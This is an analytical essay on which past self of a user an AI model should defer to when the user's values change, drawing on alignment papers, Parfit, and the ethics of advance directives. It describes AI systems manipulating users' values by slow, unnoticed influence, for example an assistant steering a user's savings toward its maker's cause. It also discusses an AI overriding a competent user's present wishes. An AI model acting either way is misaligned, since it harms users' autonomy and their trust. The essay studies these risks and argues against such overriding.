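# Choosing which past self an AI should treat as authoritative for the person it serves

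## Why an AI might defer to an earlier version of the person it serves

Researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems act in keeping with what people want or value) use the term "principal" for the person an AI assistant serves. In most alignment methods, developers collect a person's choices or ratings, fit a reward function (a rule that scores every outcome) to them, and train the system to bring about high-scoring outcomes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that this treats preferences as static, when they change as people learn, reflect, get used to their circumstances or simply drift. People rewrite their wills, leave their churches and lose interest in careers they once wanted badly. An assistant that talks with its principal every day for years may cause some of these changes.

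A person's wishes at two different times can conflict, and often an assistant cannot follow both. The natural rule is to follow the latest. A designer who worries about how those wishes were formed might give some weight to an earlier version of the person, and would then have to decide which version and how much weight.

### Changing what Paul wants

One argument for deferring to an earlier self comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The post examines the idea that people with well-behaved AI could keep their share of influence over the future by having their systems copy whatever strategy a hostile AI might use to gain influence. Persuasion may be an exception. Suppose an AI's aim is "whatever Paul wants". A rival who cannot outspend or outwit that AI can instead change what Paul wants. The AI, still working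 as intended, will then use Paul's resources to serve the rival. A system with a fully specified goal, such as making paperclips, doesn't have this weakness, because nobody can redirect it by talking to its user.

If an AI aims at what Paul wants now, a rival can redirect it by persuading Paul. One fix is to aim at what Paul wanted at an earlier date, such as last year, because later persuasion can't change that. Someone could still tamper with the record of what Paul wanted or with how the AI reads it, and the record will reflect any influence on Paul before it was made. But a designer can protect a record more easily than Paul's mind, which has to stay open to conversation.

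An AI can change what a person wants without anyone intending harm. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it could learn that soothing her worries produces more satisfaction than years of urging her towards better habits. Alice would end up content and approve of what happened, though the Alice who gave the first instruction might well be horrified.

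It is hard to say how often real assistants do anything like this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude. It looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to hand over value judgements, or produce actions out of keeping with the user's values. Severe potential for distorted belief, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave a thumbs-up to exchanges with moderate or severe potential for these problems more often than to the average exchange, which suggests that user approval is a poor check. The low rate is only partly reassuring. Privacy restrictions confined the study to single transcripts, so it could not have detected a change spread over hundreds of conversations that each look harmless, and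 Sharma and colleagues expect small instances to compound. Here, *slow manipulation* means influence that moves a person's values in steps each too small to notice or object to.

### Mara, Ilan and three reference points

Two hypothetical people illustrate the problem. Mara is 30 and wants her savings to go to her sister's children. Over the next ten years she uses an assistant daily and changes her mind in forty small ways about charity, family, what money is for and so on. At 40 she wants the savings to go to a cause that the assistant's maker favours. In a second version, she makes the same forty changes and arrives at the same wish, but through the influence of friends and books. The other person, Ilan, has used AI since he was four.

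An AI that checks Mara's present wishes against her past ones must choose which past state of hers to use, called the *reference point*. There are three main candidates.

- With a *fixed snapshot*, the AI records her values once, at her first contact with AI, and never updates the record. For Mara, that means the woman of 30 and her sister's children.
- With a *rolling window*, the AI builds the reference point from her most recent months or years and updates it continuously. If her changes came at an even pace and the window is two years long, then at 40 the oldest Mara in the window has already made thirty-two of the forty.
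- The *last endorsed state* is the most recent set of values that she examined and approved under stated conditions, for instance after a week's thought and without the assistant's help. If she last did this at 35, the reference point holds whatever she approved then, about twenty changes in.

Each candidate also needs a *tolerance*, which is how far the person's present wishes may differ from the reference point before the AI questions them. An AI with zero tolerance would pester Mara over every change of taste, but it might never mention the savings if the tolerance were wide and the window short.

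Ilan is a harder case. A snapshot of him at first contact with AI would record the values of a four-year-old. The later reference points are available, but AI influenced his values at all of them, so he has no *uninfluenced baseline*, meaning an actual state of his adult values that AI did not help to shape.

### The Anchoring Problem

The equally obvious drawback of deferring to an earlier self is that people are often right to change. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, by the philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025), considers AI advisers that try to help users live better by their own standards, and asks which version of the user sets those standards. An adviser can "drop anchor", which Lang defines as "stubbornly preserving whichever values the user set out with", or "chase the horizon" by recalibrating to whatever values and aspirations the user currently holds. Lang calls the difficulty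 of deciding between these the *Anchoring Problem*.

In Lang's example, an adviser reminds a lapsed vegetarian that she means to give up meat, and she answers that this is not who she is. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have truly changed, or she may still hold the old value and disown it because living up to it is hard, which is a form of weakness of will. An adviser that holds her to her earlier values will fail her if she has changed, and one that follows her current statements will help her make excuses if she has not. In the hardest cases, real change and weakness of will sound so alike in conversation that telling them apart seems almost hopeless, and Lang concludes that neither policy works as a blanket rule. Lang's list omits the possibility that someone else changed her values. Lang discusses influence by the adviser separately and considers it the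 more tractable worry because advertisers, campaigns and families nudge people all the time, but it is the main worry for Mara.

Practical research on assistants mostly assumes that they should follow the user's latest preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026), by Li, Paranjape and colleagues, tests whether models detect changes in a user's preferences, and it counts an answer that fits the old preference as an error. In one case, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct frameworks, but never says so. All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong answers, and the best model got 52.8% of the questions right. These models were following an earlier self by accident. This does not protect Mara, because a model that misses a change cannot question it, and she can get the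 model to follow her new wish just by stating it plainly. When the researchers added one sentence stating the change, accuracy rose by 11 to 22 points in the two recent models they tested this way.

### Goal, veto or alarm

The dilemma becomes much easier once we specify what power the earlier self has. The strongest arrangement lets the past self *set the AI's goal*, so the assistant works to get the savings to the children, whatever Mara says at 40. A *veto* is narrower: the assistant declines to help move the money to the cause, but does nothing on its own to advance the children's interests. Alice asked for a veto when she told her assistant to refuse future requests. With an *alarm*, the assistant points out that Mara's wishes have changed a lot since she was 30, perhaps shows her how they changed step by step, asks whether she means it, and then does as she says. Lang's own proposal,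 in which user and adviser reason through an apparent change together, is close to an alarm, although the adviser may wait for some justification before revising its view of the user.

A goal wrongly fixed at 30 does far more harm than a needless alarm, because it takes away Mara's control of her own savings, while the alarm only puts her through a tedious conversation. But an alarm protects her least when she most needs protection, because if the assistant has thoroughly persuaded her, she will confirm that she means it and give many reasons. So we can't fully judge the fixed snapshot, or either of its competitors, without specifying what power it would have, since a snapshot too old to set anyone's goals might still be a good trigger for a question.

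### Why a later answer differs from an earlier one

If Mara answers differently at 40 than she did at 30, an assistant can conclude very little from the change until it knows why it happened. It needs to distinguish between four possible explanations.

*Noise* is a difference in answers that doesn't reflect a difference in values, and it is common. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and included the same six pairs twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, within about two weeks, answers to an identical question changed 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. An assistant that treated every changed answer as a warning sign would often raise false alarms, especially on questions people find difficult.

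*Ordinary drift* is real change that comes with circumstances and age. Nobody steers it, and it doesn't necessarily make the person wiser. For their benchmark, Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six related preferences before and after a new experience they had planned. After 17.5% of these events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that may be noise again. But the study covered only planned events over 13 weeks, and Mara's story covers ten years, which leaves much more time for drift.

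*Growth* is change through learning, reflection or deliberate effort, as when a person finds out something true, thinks a commitment through, or practises an art in order to appreciate it. It is the clearest case of *legitimate value change*, which is change that happens in a way that gives the new values full standing. In practice, people usually treat ordinary drift as legitimate too, and Lang observes that our acceptance of such changes helps explain why people are allowed to revise their wills. The justification for accepting drift is less clear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that when values merely drift, the later ones are in no sense better informed than the earlier ones. They say the same of values that people transform by choice, so even some changes that look like growth do not make the later self a better judge.

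*Manipulation* is change that an outside party or system causes by bypassing a person's judgement instead of informing it, whether or not anyone planned it. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) uses "drift" differently, for a gradual, often unnoticed shift towards a state that would not typically have come about on its own, which is nearly the opposite of ordinary drift. Some proposals limit the size of the influence instead of judging its means. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would cap both the largest single shift a system may cause in someone's preferences and the total shift over a period, each measured against a baseline course of development. Mara's case shows why the cap on the total is needed, since each of her forty steps could easily pass a single-step limit.

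All four can look the same in a person's choices. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer and fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should ignore the change, or working out what they think, in which case it should follow it. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even repeated over time, are not enough to tell which.

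### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Better information about a person may not settle which of the person's selves an AI should follow, and the model in Carroll and colleagues shows why. At each step *t*, the world is in some state s_t and the person is in a cognitive state θ_t, which includes beliefs, moods and preferences. The AI takes an action a_t, which can affect both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, θ_{t+1}. In state θ, the person scores events by a reward function R_θ, but in a different state θ′ the person may score the same events differently, by R_θ′. Standard models have a single reward function, whereas this one has several, so a designer has to decide which self's scores count.

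Bob has two possible states, natural and influenced. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy videos, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural one. Natural Bob gives 10 points to a step without videos and −100 to a step with them, even if he might have become a conspiracy theorist by then. Influenced Bob gives −100 to a step without videos and 100 to a step with them, even if he might have stopped believing by then. The totals over three steps, starting from natural Bob, are as follows.

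| Whose scores count | Never show the videos | Always show the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob throughout | 30 | −300 |
| Influenced Bob throughout | −300 | 300 |
| Whichever Bob is present at each step | 30 | 100 |

No policy is best by the scores of both natural Bob and influenced Bob. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*. The rule in the last row recommends turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, though it looks like a fair compromise, because one step at −100 is outweighed by a run of later steps at 100. Over two steps it would have left him alone (20 points against 0), so under this rule a longer relationship with the AI makes the conversion worthwhile. A defender of the rule could reply that natural Bob should have objected more strongly, in proportion to the time at stake. But influenced Bob may then raise his scores in response, and the two can keep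 escalating indefinitely.

Most readers will side with natural Bob, but that does not show that the earlier, untouched self should take priority in general. In a second story from the same paper, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana does not want nudges, but energised Diana wants them, even for the times when she is tired. Here many people favour energised Diana, the self that the AI brought about. The numbers and transitions are identical to Bob's, so whatever separates the two cases lies outside the model.

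The model can at least express the difference between the two versions of Mara's story, because it defines influence by comparison with how a person would have developed had the AI done nothing. Without the assistant, Mara would still have reached the new wish if friends and books changed her mind, but presumably not if the assistant did. But the assistant sees the same forty changes in the same order in both versions, and nobody can ask the Mara who lived those ten years without it. Even if we knew she would not have reached the wish, that would show only that the assistant caused the change, just as the trainer caused Diana's. To side with the Mara of 30, a designer needs some reason to think that she has a claim on the Mara of 40, and having come first is not obviously such a reason.

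## What could give a past self authority over a later one

A designer might consult the Mara of 30 for two reasons. Her views may be good evidence of what Mara really values, which would give her *evidential authority*. Or she may have a claim to obedience whether or not she was right, as a will binds an executor even if its writer misjudged the heirs. This is *normative authority*. The difference matters when a better source turns up. If Mara's diary from the age of 34 was fuller and more careful than anything she said at 30, an assistant looking for evidence should switch to the diary, but one that had made the Mara of 30 a promise would still have to keep it.

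### The earlier self as evidence

The argument for evidential authority has three premises and a conclusion.

1. There is a fact about what Mara would want at 40 if nobody had manipulated her, and what she says at 40 may not match it.
2. What she wanted at 30 is evidence about that fact.
3. Her views at 40 don't already take that evidence into account.
4. An assistant that is supposed to get the fact right should therefore give some weight to what she wanted at 30.

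Premise 3 is usually false, for a reason *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives when discussing people whose values are estimates of what is objectively worthwhile. Such a person can normally ignore her old estimates, because her present ones already draw on whatever wisdom they held. Her grandmother's estimates can still teach her something, because she may never have taken them in. Mara at 40 remembers what she knew at 30 about her sister's children and has learned a good deal since, so by this reasoning, consulting her younger self separately would count the same evidence twice.

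Manipulation changes this because it bypasses a person's judgement. Mara may remember exactly why she wanted to provide for the children but no longer find those reasons persuasive, even though she never found anything wrong with them. Her earlier opinion then contains information that her later one lacks.

How much evidence Mara's statement at 40 gives about what she would want without manipulation depends on how strongly one suspects manipulation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that an unmanipulated Mara would favour the cause at 40, based on her wishes at 30 and how often people change over ten years. Suppose also that she reports her values correctly 95% of the time if she hasn't been manipulated, but names the cause whatever she would otherwise have wanted if she has. She now names the cause.

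| Chance that someone manipulated her | Chance that she would have favoured the cause anyway |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 100% | 20% |

In the last row, her words carry no information, so the assistant has only her earlier wishes to guide it. But even a one-in-ten suspicion makes a large difference, and nothing about Mara at 30 helps the assistant decide whether one in ten is right.

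There is no general reason to assume that earlier selves are better witnesses than later ones. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers both the hope that people grow wiser with age and the fear that time corrupts them (many poets, Parfit remarks, make worse and worse selections of their own poems), and finds neither more likely in general. A past self's value as a witness therefore depends on things like how much she knew and who had been influencing her. Parfit also points out that if I ask why I should be more likely to be right now than I was ten years ago, I should also ask why I should be more likely to be right than other well-informed people. Mara's past selves do have an advantage over strangers in knowing what Mara values, but her sister, who has known her for forty years, might be a better source than a short questionnaire that Mara filled in at 30.

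### The Russian's promise

Normative authority needs a different argument. A defender has to show that the earlier self acquired a claim, that the claim outlasts the wish behind it, and that the later self cannot waive it. Parfit describes a case meant to meet all three conditions.

A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he later begs her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

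Most people think that someone of sound mind can release another person from a promise made to him. Adding "even if I ask you to" doesn't change that. Parfit compares a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later contrary order, but who then orders a retreat. The troops should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement. If you promise never to give me cigarettes, my begging for one doesn't release you, because addiction is affecting my judgement, and the sailors were right to ignore Odysseus while the Sirens sang. But Parfit stipulates that the wife sees no such defect in her middle-aged husband. She can think herself bound only if she believes she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her. She is then like someone who promised a dying friend to look after his children.

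This explanation weakens the earlier self's claim to authority. If the young man and the landowner are so distinct that the landowner cannot release his wife from a promise she made to the young man, it becomes less clear why the young man should decide what happens to the landowner's estates. The problem is less severe in the story because the wife only withholds her consent, which is a veto in the terms used for Mara. It would be much stranger for her to take land from her husband on the young man's behalf if the young man had signed nothing.

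It is also hard to know when a new self has arrived. Parfit admits that there are no fixed criteria and that people can draw the line insincerely, like a man who robbed a bank this morning and says that only his past self did it. The wife has love and long acquaintance to guide her. Mara made forty small changes, and an assistant would find no obvious date on which a new self replaced the old one.

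Designers can avoid some of this through the wording of the promise. Parfit points out that we can ask people to promise to help "you, and all of your later selves", and that such a promise survives any change in our character. If an assistant made this kind of commitment to Mara at 30, it would also owe the commitment to Mara at 40, and she could presumably release the assistant from it. A commitment only to her 30-year-old self would be harder to escape, though few people would notice the difference when signing up at that age.

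### Wishes that nobody holds any more

The Russian obtained a promise, but most people leave behind only their old wishes. Parfit asks whether those wishes still count. The question is part of his argument against the self-interest theory, which tells each person to do whatever will make his own life go best. On one version of the theory, a life goes better the more of the person's desires are fulfilled.

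Some desires leave nothing to honour once they lapse. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want to only if I still feel like it then. Parfit calls such desires conditional on their own persistence. Other desires don't have this condition. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and making regular payments to a preservation fund. Above all, he wants the city to survive and to be one of its saviours, whatever he may come to want later. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about Venice. If timing makes no difference to how much a desire counts, fifty years of strong desire may outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left, in which case it would be irrational to stop paying.

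Parfit expects this conclusion to embarrass the theory's defenders. Between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted more than anything to be a poet, and he never came to think poetry less worthwhile. Yet it is hard to believe that he has a strong reason to write poems now that he no longer wants to. Parfit argues that a theorist who lets us ignore past desires needs a new explanation of why we must give full weight to future ones.

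Parfit treats desires that rest on values or ideals separately. He thinks a person who loses such a desire by changing his mind can rationally ignore it, because it depended on a judgement he now rejects. He makes an exception for the minority of cases in which the person regards the change as a corruption. Mara's wish to provide for the children presumably rested on what she thought about family, so this exception might protect her. But a skilful manipulator will leave her feeling that she has grown, and then the exception won't apply.

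Philosophers have since disagreed about whether fulfilling a wish that a person no longer holds benefits anyone. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, describes someone who wants in 2010 to climb Everest in 2012, develops an aversion to the idea in 2011, and is then forced to climb it anyway. It seems perverse to tell him on the summit that he is getting what he wanted. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, nevertheless argues that satisfying desires a person no longer holds does affect how well his life goes, and Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case for ignoring them. Dorsey's later paper, *Prudence and past selves* (2018), argues that present acts can benefit past selves and that standard accounts of prudence have trouble accommodating this. Dorsey's reason for caring about those benefits is roughly reciprocity.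 If I expect my future selves to cooperate in my present projects, I owe my past selves similar treatment. That would give Mara at 30 some claim on Mara at 40, but only as strong a claim as Mara at 20 had on Mara at 30.

The simplest way to include past wishes is to weigh every preference by its strength alone, whenever the person held it, but this can let a preference someone has dropped override her current one. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives an example in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*. Tom is wondering whether to sell a house he inherited from his parents, and has no preference himself. His sister used to be strongly against selling, but recently she has come to favour it, though less strongly. If only strength counts, Tom should keep the house and frustrate his sister's current preference for the sake of one she no longer holds. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that many people would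 accept this. Counting only the pleasure people get when their preferences come true would exclude such past preferences, but it would also exclude many present ones that matter to people, such as a parent's wish for her daughters to be happy whether or not she ever hears about it.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, agrees with Parfit that our ideals don't depend on our continuing to hold them. I can want now to be honest in the future, even in a future where I have become dishonest and stopped caring. But Bykvist argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, not on how she would have felt had she never led it. The paper compares whole possible lives and leaves aside changes within a single life. Bykvist later addressed those changes and defended diagonalism, a constraint that ties a person's well-being at a time to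 her attitudes at that time. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues against it. A view of this kind is uncomfortable in Mara's case, because it implies that a contented victim of manipulation may be doing very well.

Even if Bruckner is right, that doesn't give an assistant permission to act. All these arguments are about what would benefit Mara or what she has reason to do. A financial adviser who knows of a better investment still has no right to move a client's money into it after the client has refused.

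### Debts to an earlier self

Pettigrew makes the more promising suggestion that earlier selves have a claim because of what they gave up. In Pettigrew's example, Roshni's grandmother did hard manual work to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling, and later put aside her painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. The grandmother has died, and Roshni, who slightly prefers not to go to university, knows that her grandmother wanted her to go. Pettigrew thinks that Roshni should give this wish some weight, and that how much depends partly on the sacrifices. This dependence distinguishes normative from evidential authority, because if the grandmother's wishes mattered only as evidence of the value of education, her sacrifices would make no difference.

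The same goes for selves within one life. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine spent years practising music and studying when she would rather have been with her friends. Two weeks ago she stopped caring about music and took up particle physics, and her earlier studying won her a university place. When old friends ask her to join a band, Pettigrew concludes that she owes her past selves some consideration. The *Beneficiary Principle* generalizes this: a self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves must give their preferences some weight. The weight increases with the size of the sacrifice, and the obligation is stronger if the later self sought the benefit.

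Whether this principle applies to Mara's savings depends on why the earlier Mara went without things to build them up. To prevent people from doing favours in order to control the recipient, Pettigrew counts an act as a sacrifice only if the person doesn't expect compensation and wouldn't receive any if her intentions were fulfilled. If Roshni's grandmother taught her so that Roshni would go to university, she made an investment, and Roshni owes her nothing under this principle. If she taught her so that Roshni could go if she wished, she made a sacrifice. Likewise, the earlier Mara has a claim on her later self if she saved to give that self a free choice, but not if she saved so that the children would get the money. The principle therefore gives the least support to the earlier self who most wanted to settle the matter. Where it does apply, it gives the earlier Mara some weight in the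 later Mara's deliberation but no power to overrule her.

Pettigrew also describes a group of captives who take turns deciding for everyone. Whoever is deciding should consider the others simply because they can't act for themselves, and the selves in a life are in a similar position. This argument doesn't require a past self to have sacrificed anything, but it applies equally to future selves, such as Mara at 50, who also has to live with the decision.

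### Margo and the directive she signed

Doctors face a version of this problem when a patient can no longer decide for herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the prevailing view is that they should follow her *advance directive*, the instructions she left while competent, if there is one. Without a directive, whoever decides for her should choose what she would have chosen or, if that is impossible to work out, what is best for her. Following a decision she actually made in advance means respecting her *precedent autonomy*.

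The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this ordering in *Life's Dominion* (1993). His example is Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin imagines that years earlier, when fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia. He also imagines that she now has such an illness, that treatment would work, and that she is enjoying her days.

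Dworkin concludes that doctors should obey the document. One argument starts from consent. Doctors may not treat a competent patient against her will, even for her own good, and *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* describes how Dworkin extends that protection to decisions made in advance. Another argument distinguishes *experiential interests*, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences, from *critical interests*, which are interests in the success of what one values. If you no longer enjoy playing with dolls, nobody can now satisfy the interest you once had in it, but we can preserve a wooden boat for the sake of the sailor who loved it, even after his death. Margo's wish to avoid an undignified old age is a critical interest. She defined it for herself while she was capable of doing so, and she can no longer define another in its place, so for Dworkin it is still her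 most important interest.

In 1986, before Dworkin's book appeared, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected to giving directives this kind of power. She argued that a decision about treatment can affect only the present and the future, so a doctor should ask what is best for the patient now. It may be sad that the patient's earlier wishes went unfulfilled, but treatment can't repair that. The sailor's boat is a fair answer to this, since it shows that some past interests can still be satisfied. Dresser's other objection is harder to answer. Dementia may change a patient so deeply that she is no longer the person who signed the directive, and one person may not sign away another's treatment.

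Other philosophers have tried to limit the scope of this objection. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that the patient's predecessor has something like a property right over her, but only if she has lost the mental capacities that give persons their rights and so is no longer a person. Jeff McMahan allows that she may be the same individual but argues that the concern two selves should have for each other weakens as the psychological ties between them weaken. He still sides with the earlier person against a patient who is no longer a person, partly because the earlier self was rational and autonomous for the longer and more substantial part of the life.

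Agnieszka Jaworska disagrees with Dworkin about when a patient loses authority over her own treatment. For Dworkin, people are autonomous if they can act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self". Jaworska finds two abilities in this, valuing something and putting the value into practice, and Alzheimer's can destroy the second while leaving the first. A patient in the middle stages may be too confused to arrange a visit from her family but still care deeply about them. Jaworska argues that anyone who can still value things keeps authority over her own treatment, and that those around her should help her act on her values. Seana Shiffrin requires even less, giving weight to the present choices of anyone who can exercise a will. A defender of Dworkin can reply to Shiffrin that mere preferences matter less than values, but this doesn't answer Jaworska, because her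 patient still has values.

These disagreements all concern people who have lost much of their mental capacity. At 40, Mara is a person with values and a will, and she acts on her values competently. By Dworkin's, Jaworska's or Shiffrin's standard, she runs her own affairs. Dworkin's argument even seems to favour her, since it gives priority to interests that a capable person has defined for herself, and Mara has defined new ones. The younger Mara's only possible claim to authority rests on the word "genuine", because under some theories of autonomy, whether a value is a person's own depends on how she acquired it.

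### Binding oneself in advance

People with recurrent mental illness sometimes do what the Russian did. While well, a person signs a *self-binding directive*, or Ulysses contract, which tells clinicians to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses. In a UK survey of people with bipolar disorder, published in 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues found that 82% of the 565 respondents who explained their views supported such directives. Of these supporters, 89% said their main reason was that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. About 12% of the 565 rejected the idea, some of whom worried about human rights or said their thinking was valid when they were ill.

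These supporters have experienced both states. Many have been ill, recovered, looked back on what they did, and decided which self they trust. After the next episode, they can judge whether the directive served them well and change it if it didn't. Mara may never have a comparable recovery. If the assistant shifted her values slowly and the change lasts, no later Mara will look back and be glad of the restraint.

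Whether a person can legally revoke a directive depends largely on whether she still has capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person can withdraw an advance refusal of treatment at any time while she has the capacity to do so. In Washington State, a patient with capacity can revoke a mental health directive, and when she writes it she chooses whether she will also be able to revoke it while incapacitated. These directives can therefore bind her only once she has lost capacity. If Mara had signed something similar about her savings, she could easily cancel it at 40 with the assistant's help.

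### Whether suspicion can replace incapacity

In medicine, a person's earlier wishes can prevail over later ones when she has lost capacity. If the later Mara is competent, the earlier one needs another basis for authority, and the natural candidate is that the later one was manipulated. The law of wills offers some support, since a court can set aside a will that a person of sound mind signed under undue influence, and an earlier will may then take effect. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that outside forces can change our values and that philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy, so there is little settled theory to borrow.

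Manipulation differs from incapacity in ways that make it a poor trigger for giving a past self authority. A doctor can assess capacity by talking to the patient and checking whether she understands the decision and its consequences. Mara would pass easily. Finding manipulation requires reconstructing how she came to hold her views over ten years and judging which influences informed her judgement and which bypassed it. Severe dementia also affects nearly all of a patient's decisions, whereas manipulation may have affected only Mara's views about charity. At most, then, a finding of manipulation should suspend only her wish about charity.

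If someone manipulated Mara into favouring the cause, her present wish loses some or all of its standing, but it doesn't follow that her wish at 30 should govern. She might have outgrown it anyway. When a patient's current refusal doesn't count, doctors turn to an old directive because she cannot make a fresh decision, but Mara can. Unless she had bound herself earlier, evidence of manipulation is a reason to help her decide again under better conditions, with her wish at 30 as evidence to consider.

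Someone also has to decide whether Mara was manipulated. The assistant has the fullest record, but in one version of the story it is the manipulator, and its maker profits if Mara keeps her new wish. Even if the assistant were honest, letting it overrule her whenever it suspects manipulation would be dangerous, because her requests can look the same whether a friend persuaded her with a good argument or a stranger with a bad one. Mara will sincerely deny that anything happened. She could name somebody to judge for her, as patients do when they appoint a relative to make medical decisions. The President's Council on Bioethics considered such appointments wise, but argued that no legal instrument can replace good decisions made on the spot. Mara's closest relative is the sister whose children would get the money, so she would need to pick someone with nothing to gain.

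The best available procedure is probably for Mara to decide in advance, while nobody has a reason to dispute her judgement, who may raise the alarm and what counts as a warning sign. She might write that if she ever wants to give most of her savings to a cause connected with the assistant's maker, the assistant must wait three months and tell a named friend. This copies the most useful part of a psychiatric directive, and nobody has to prove manipulation. It will also delay her if she has come to admire the cause without being manipulated, but a mistaken three-month wait would do much less harm than a mistaken and irrevocable instruction to favour the children.

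### Which past self each authority picks out

The past self with the most evidential authority is the one who was best informed and least tampered with, and she need not be the earliest. A past self gains normative authority by deliberately binding her later selves, even if she knew little at the time. The two kinds of authority can belong to different selves. Suppose that at 33 Mara told the assistant never to help move her savings away from her children without her friend's agreement. At 36 she spent six months without the assistant, read widely about charities, and decided that she would like to split the money. Her 36-year-old self has more evidential authority, but her 33-year-old self has normative authority because she gave the instruction. If Mara had cancelled the instruction at 36, it would be hard to find grounds for keeping it in force. If she had instead forgotten that it existed,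 the assistant would have to honour the friend's veto and also tell Mara at 40 what she had concluded at 36.

In the original story Mara bound nobody, so her 30-year-old self has no claim of that kind, and what she wanted then matters mainly as evidence. Evidence can justify an alarm, and strong evidence a persistent one, but the decision about the savings is still Mara's.

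## A fixed snapshot taken at first contact with AI

A fixed snapshot records the principal's values once, at her first contact with AI. In the notation used for Bob, it is R_θ0, her reward function at step 0. If the snapshot sets the assistant's goal, the assistant scores every later event by R_θ0, even decades later, and follows the policy with the highest expected total. The assistant can also use these scores to decide which requests to refuse, if the snapshot works as a veto, or which to question, if it works as an alarm.

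The main argument for a fixed snapshot is that nothing that happens to Mara after the recording can change it, however gradually. The snapshot is also easy to audit. Mara could leave a sealed copy with her lawyer at 30, and at 40 anyone could check that the assistant was still using the same one. Another argument rests on the intuition, described by Carroll and colleagues, that an AI has no incentive to change a person's values if its objective ignores such changes. An assistant that works for the Mara of 30 gains nothing by persuading the Mara of 40 to want something easier to provide.

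### Which contact comes first

So far, Mara's first contact with AI has been the day she set up her assistant, at 30, as a personal agent with access to her messages and bank accounts. But suppose that at 17 she joined a video app on which a recommender system chose what she saw next, and that at 27 she asked a chatbot to improve a job application. Each of these three events is a first contact with some kind of AI.

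An assistant would handle Mara's money differently depending on which of the three snapshots it used. At 17 she had no savings and no nieces or nephews, and she would have given anything she had to an animal shelter. At 27 she was saving for a flat. The snapshot from 30 is the only one in which she wanted to provide for her sister's children. If the assistant used the snapshot from 17, her wish at 40 to give to a cause might not trigger an alarm, because she was already willing to give to one at 17.

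The argument for the earliest date is that recommenders influence people too. Carroll and colleagues note that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) typically maximise the engagement users show at each moment. This is close to the rule under which the AI should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A snapshot of Mara's values at 30 would therefore include any effects of thirteen years of recommended videos. But nobody recorded her values at 17, and few adults would want an AI to manage their finances according to the values they held as teenagers.

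A more workable rule is to take the snapshot before the influence that the designer wants to detect. If the worry is that this assistant and its maker will change Mara's mind, the right date is the day before she starts using it. But if she switches to a new assistant at 36, she has a new first contact, and a company could exploit this by relaunching its product under another name to get a fresh baseline. If the assistant interviews Mara during setup, its choice of questions can influence her answers, so someone else should record them. Even then, the snapshot will not show what she would have valued in a world without AI, and for someone like Ilan, no date would give a snapshot that came close to showing this.

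### Derek and the life of a poet

The intuition about incentives is wrong. Carroll and colleagues found that an AI maximising R_θ0 could fail in two ways. It may hold people to values they would have outgrown, which is *lock-in*, or it may change their values as a side effect of serving the old ones.

Bob's case illustrates lock-in if the snapshot is taken after the conspiracy videos have influenced him. An AI with that snapshot as its goal will keep showing him the videos forever. If he recovered and asked it to stop, the policy that best fits the snapshot would be to convert him again. Retaking the snapshot might not help, because if the videos still influence him, he would ask to stay that way. A more ordinary example is a therapy chatbot whose user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he signs up. The chatbot would probably encourage those patterns even if he was bound to question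 them later.

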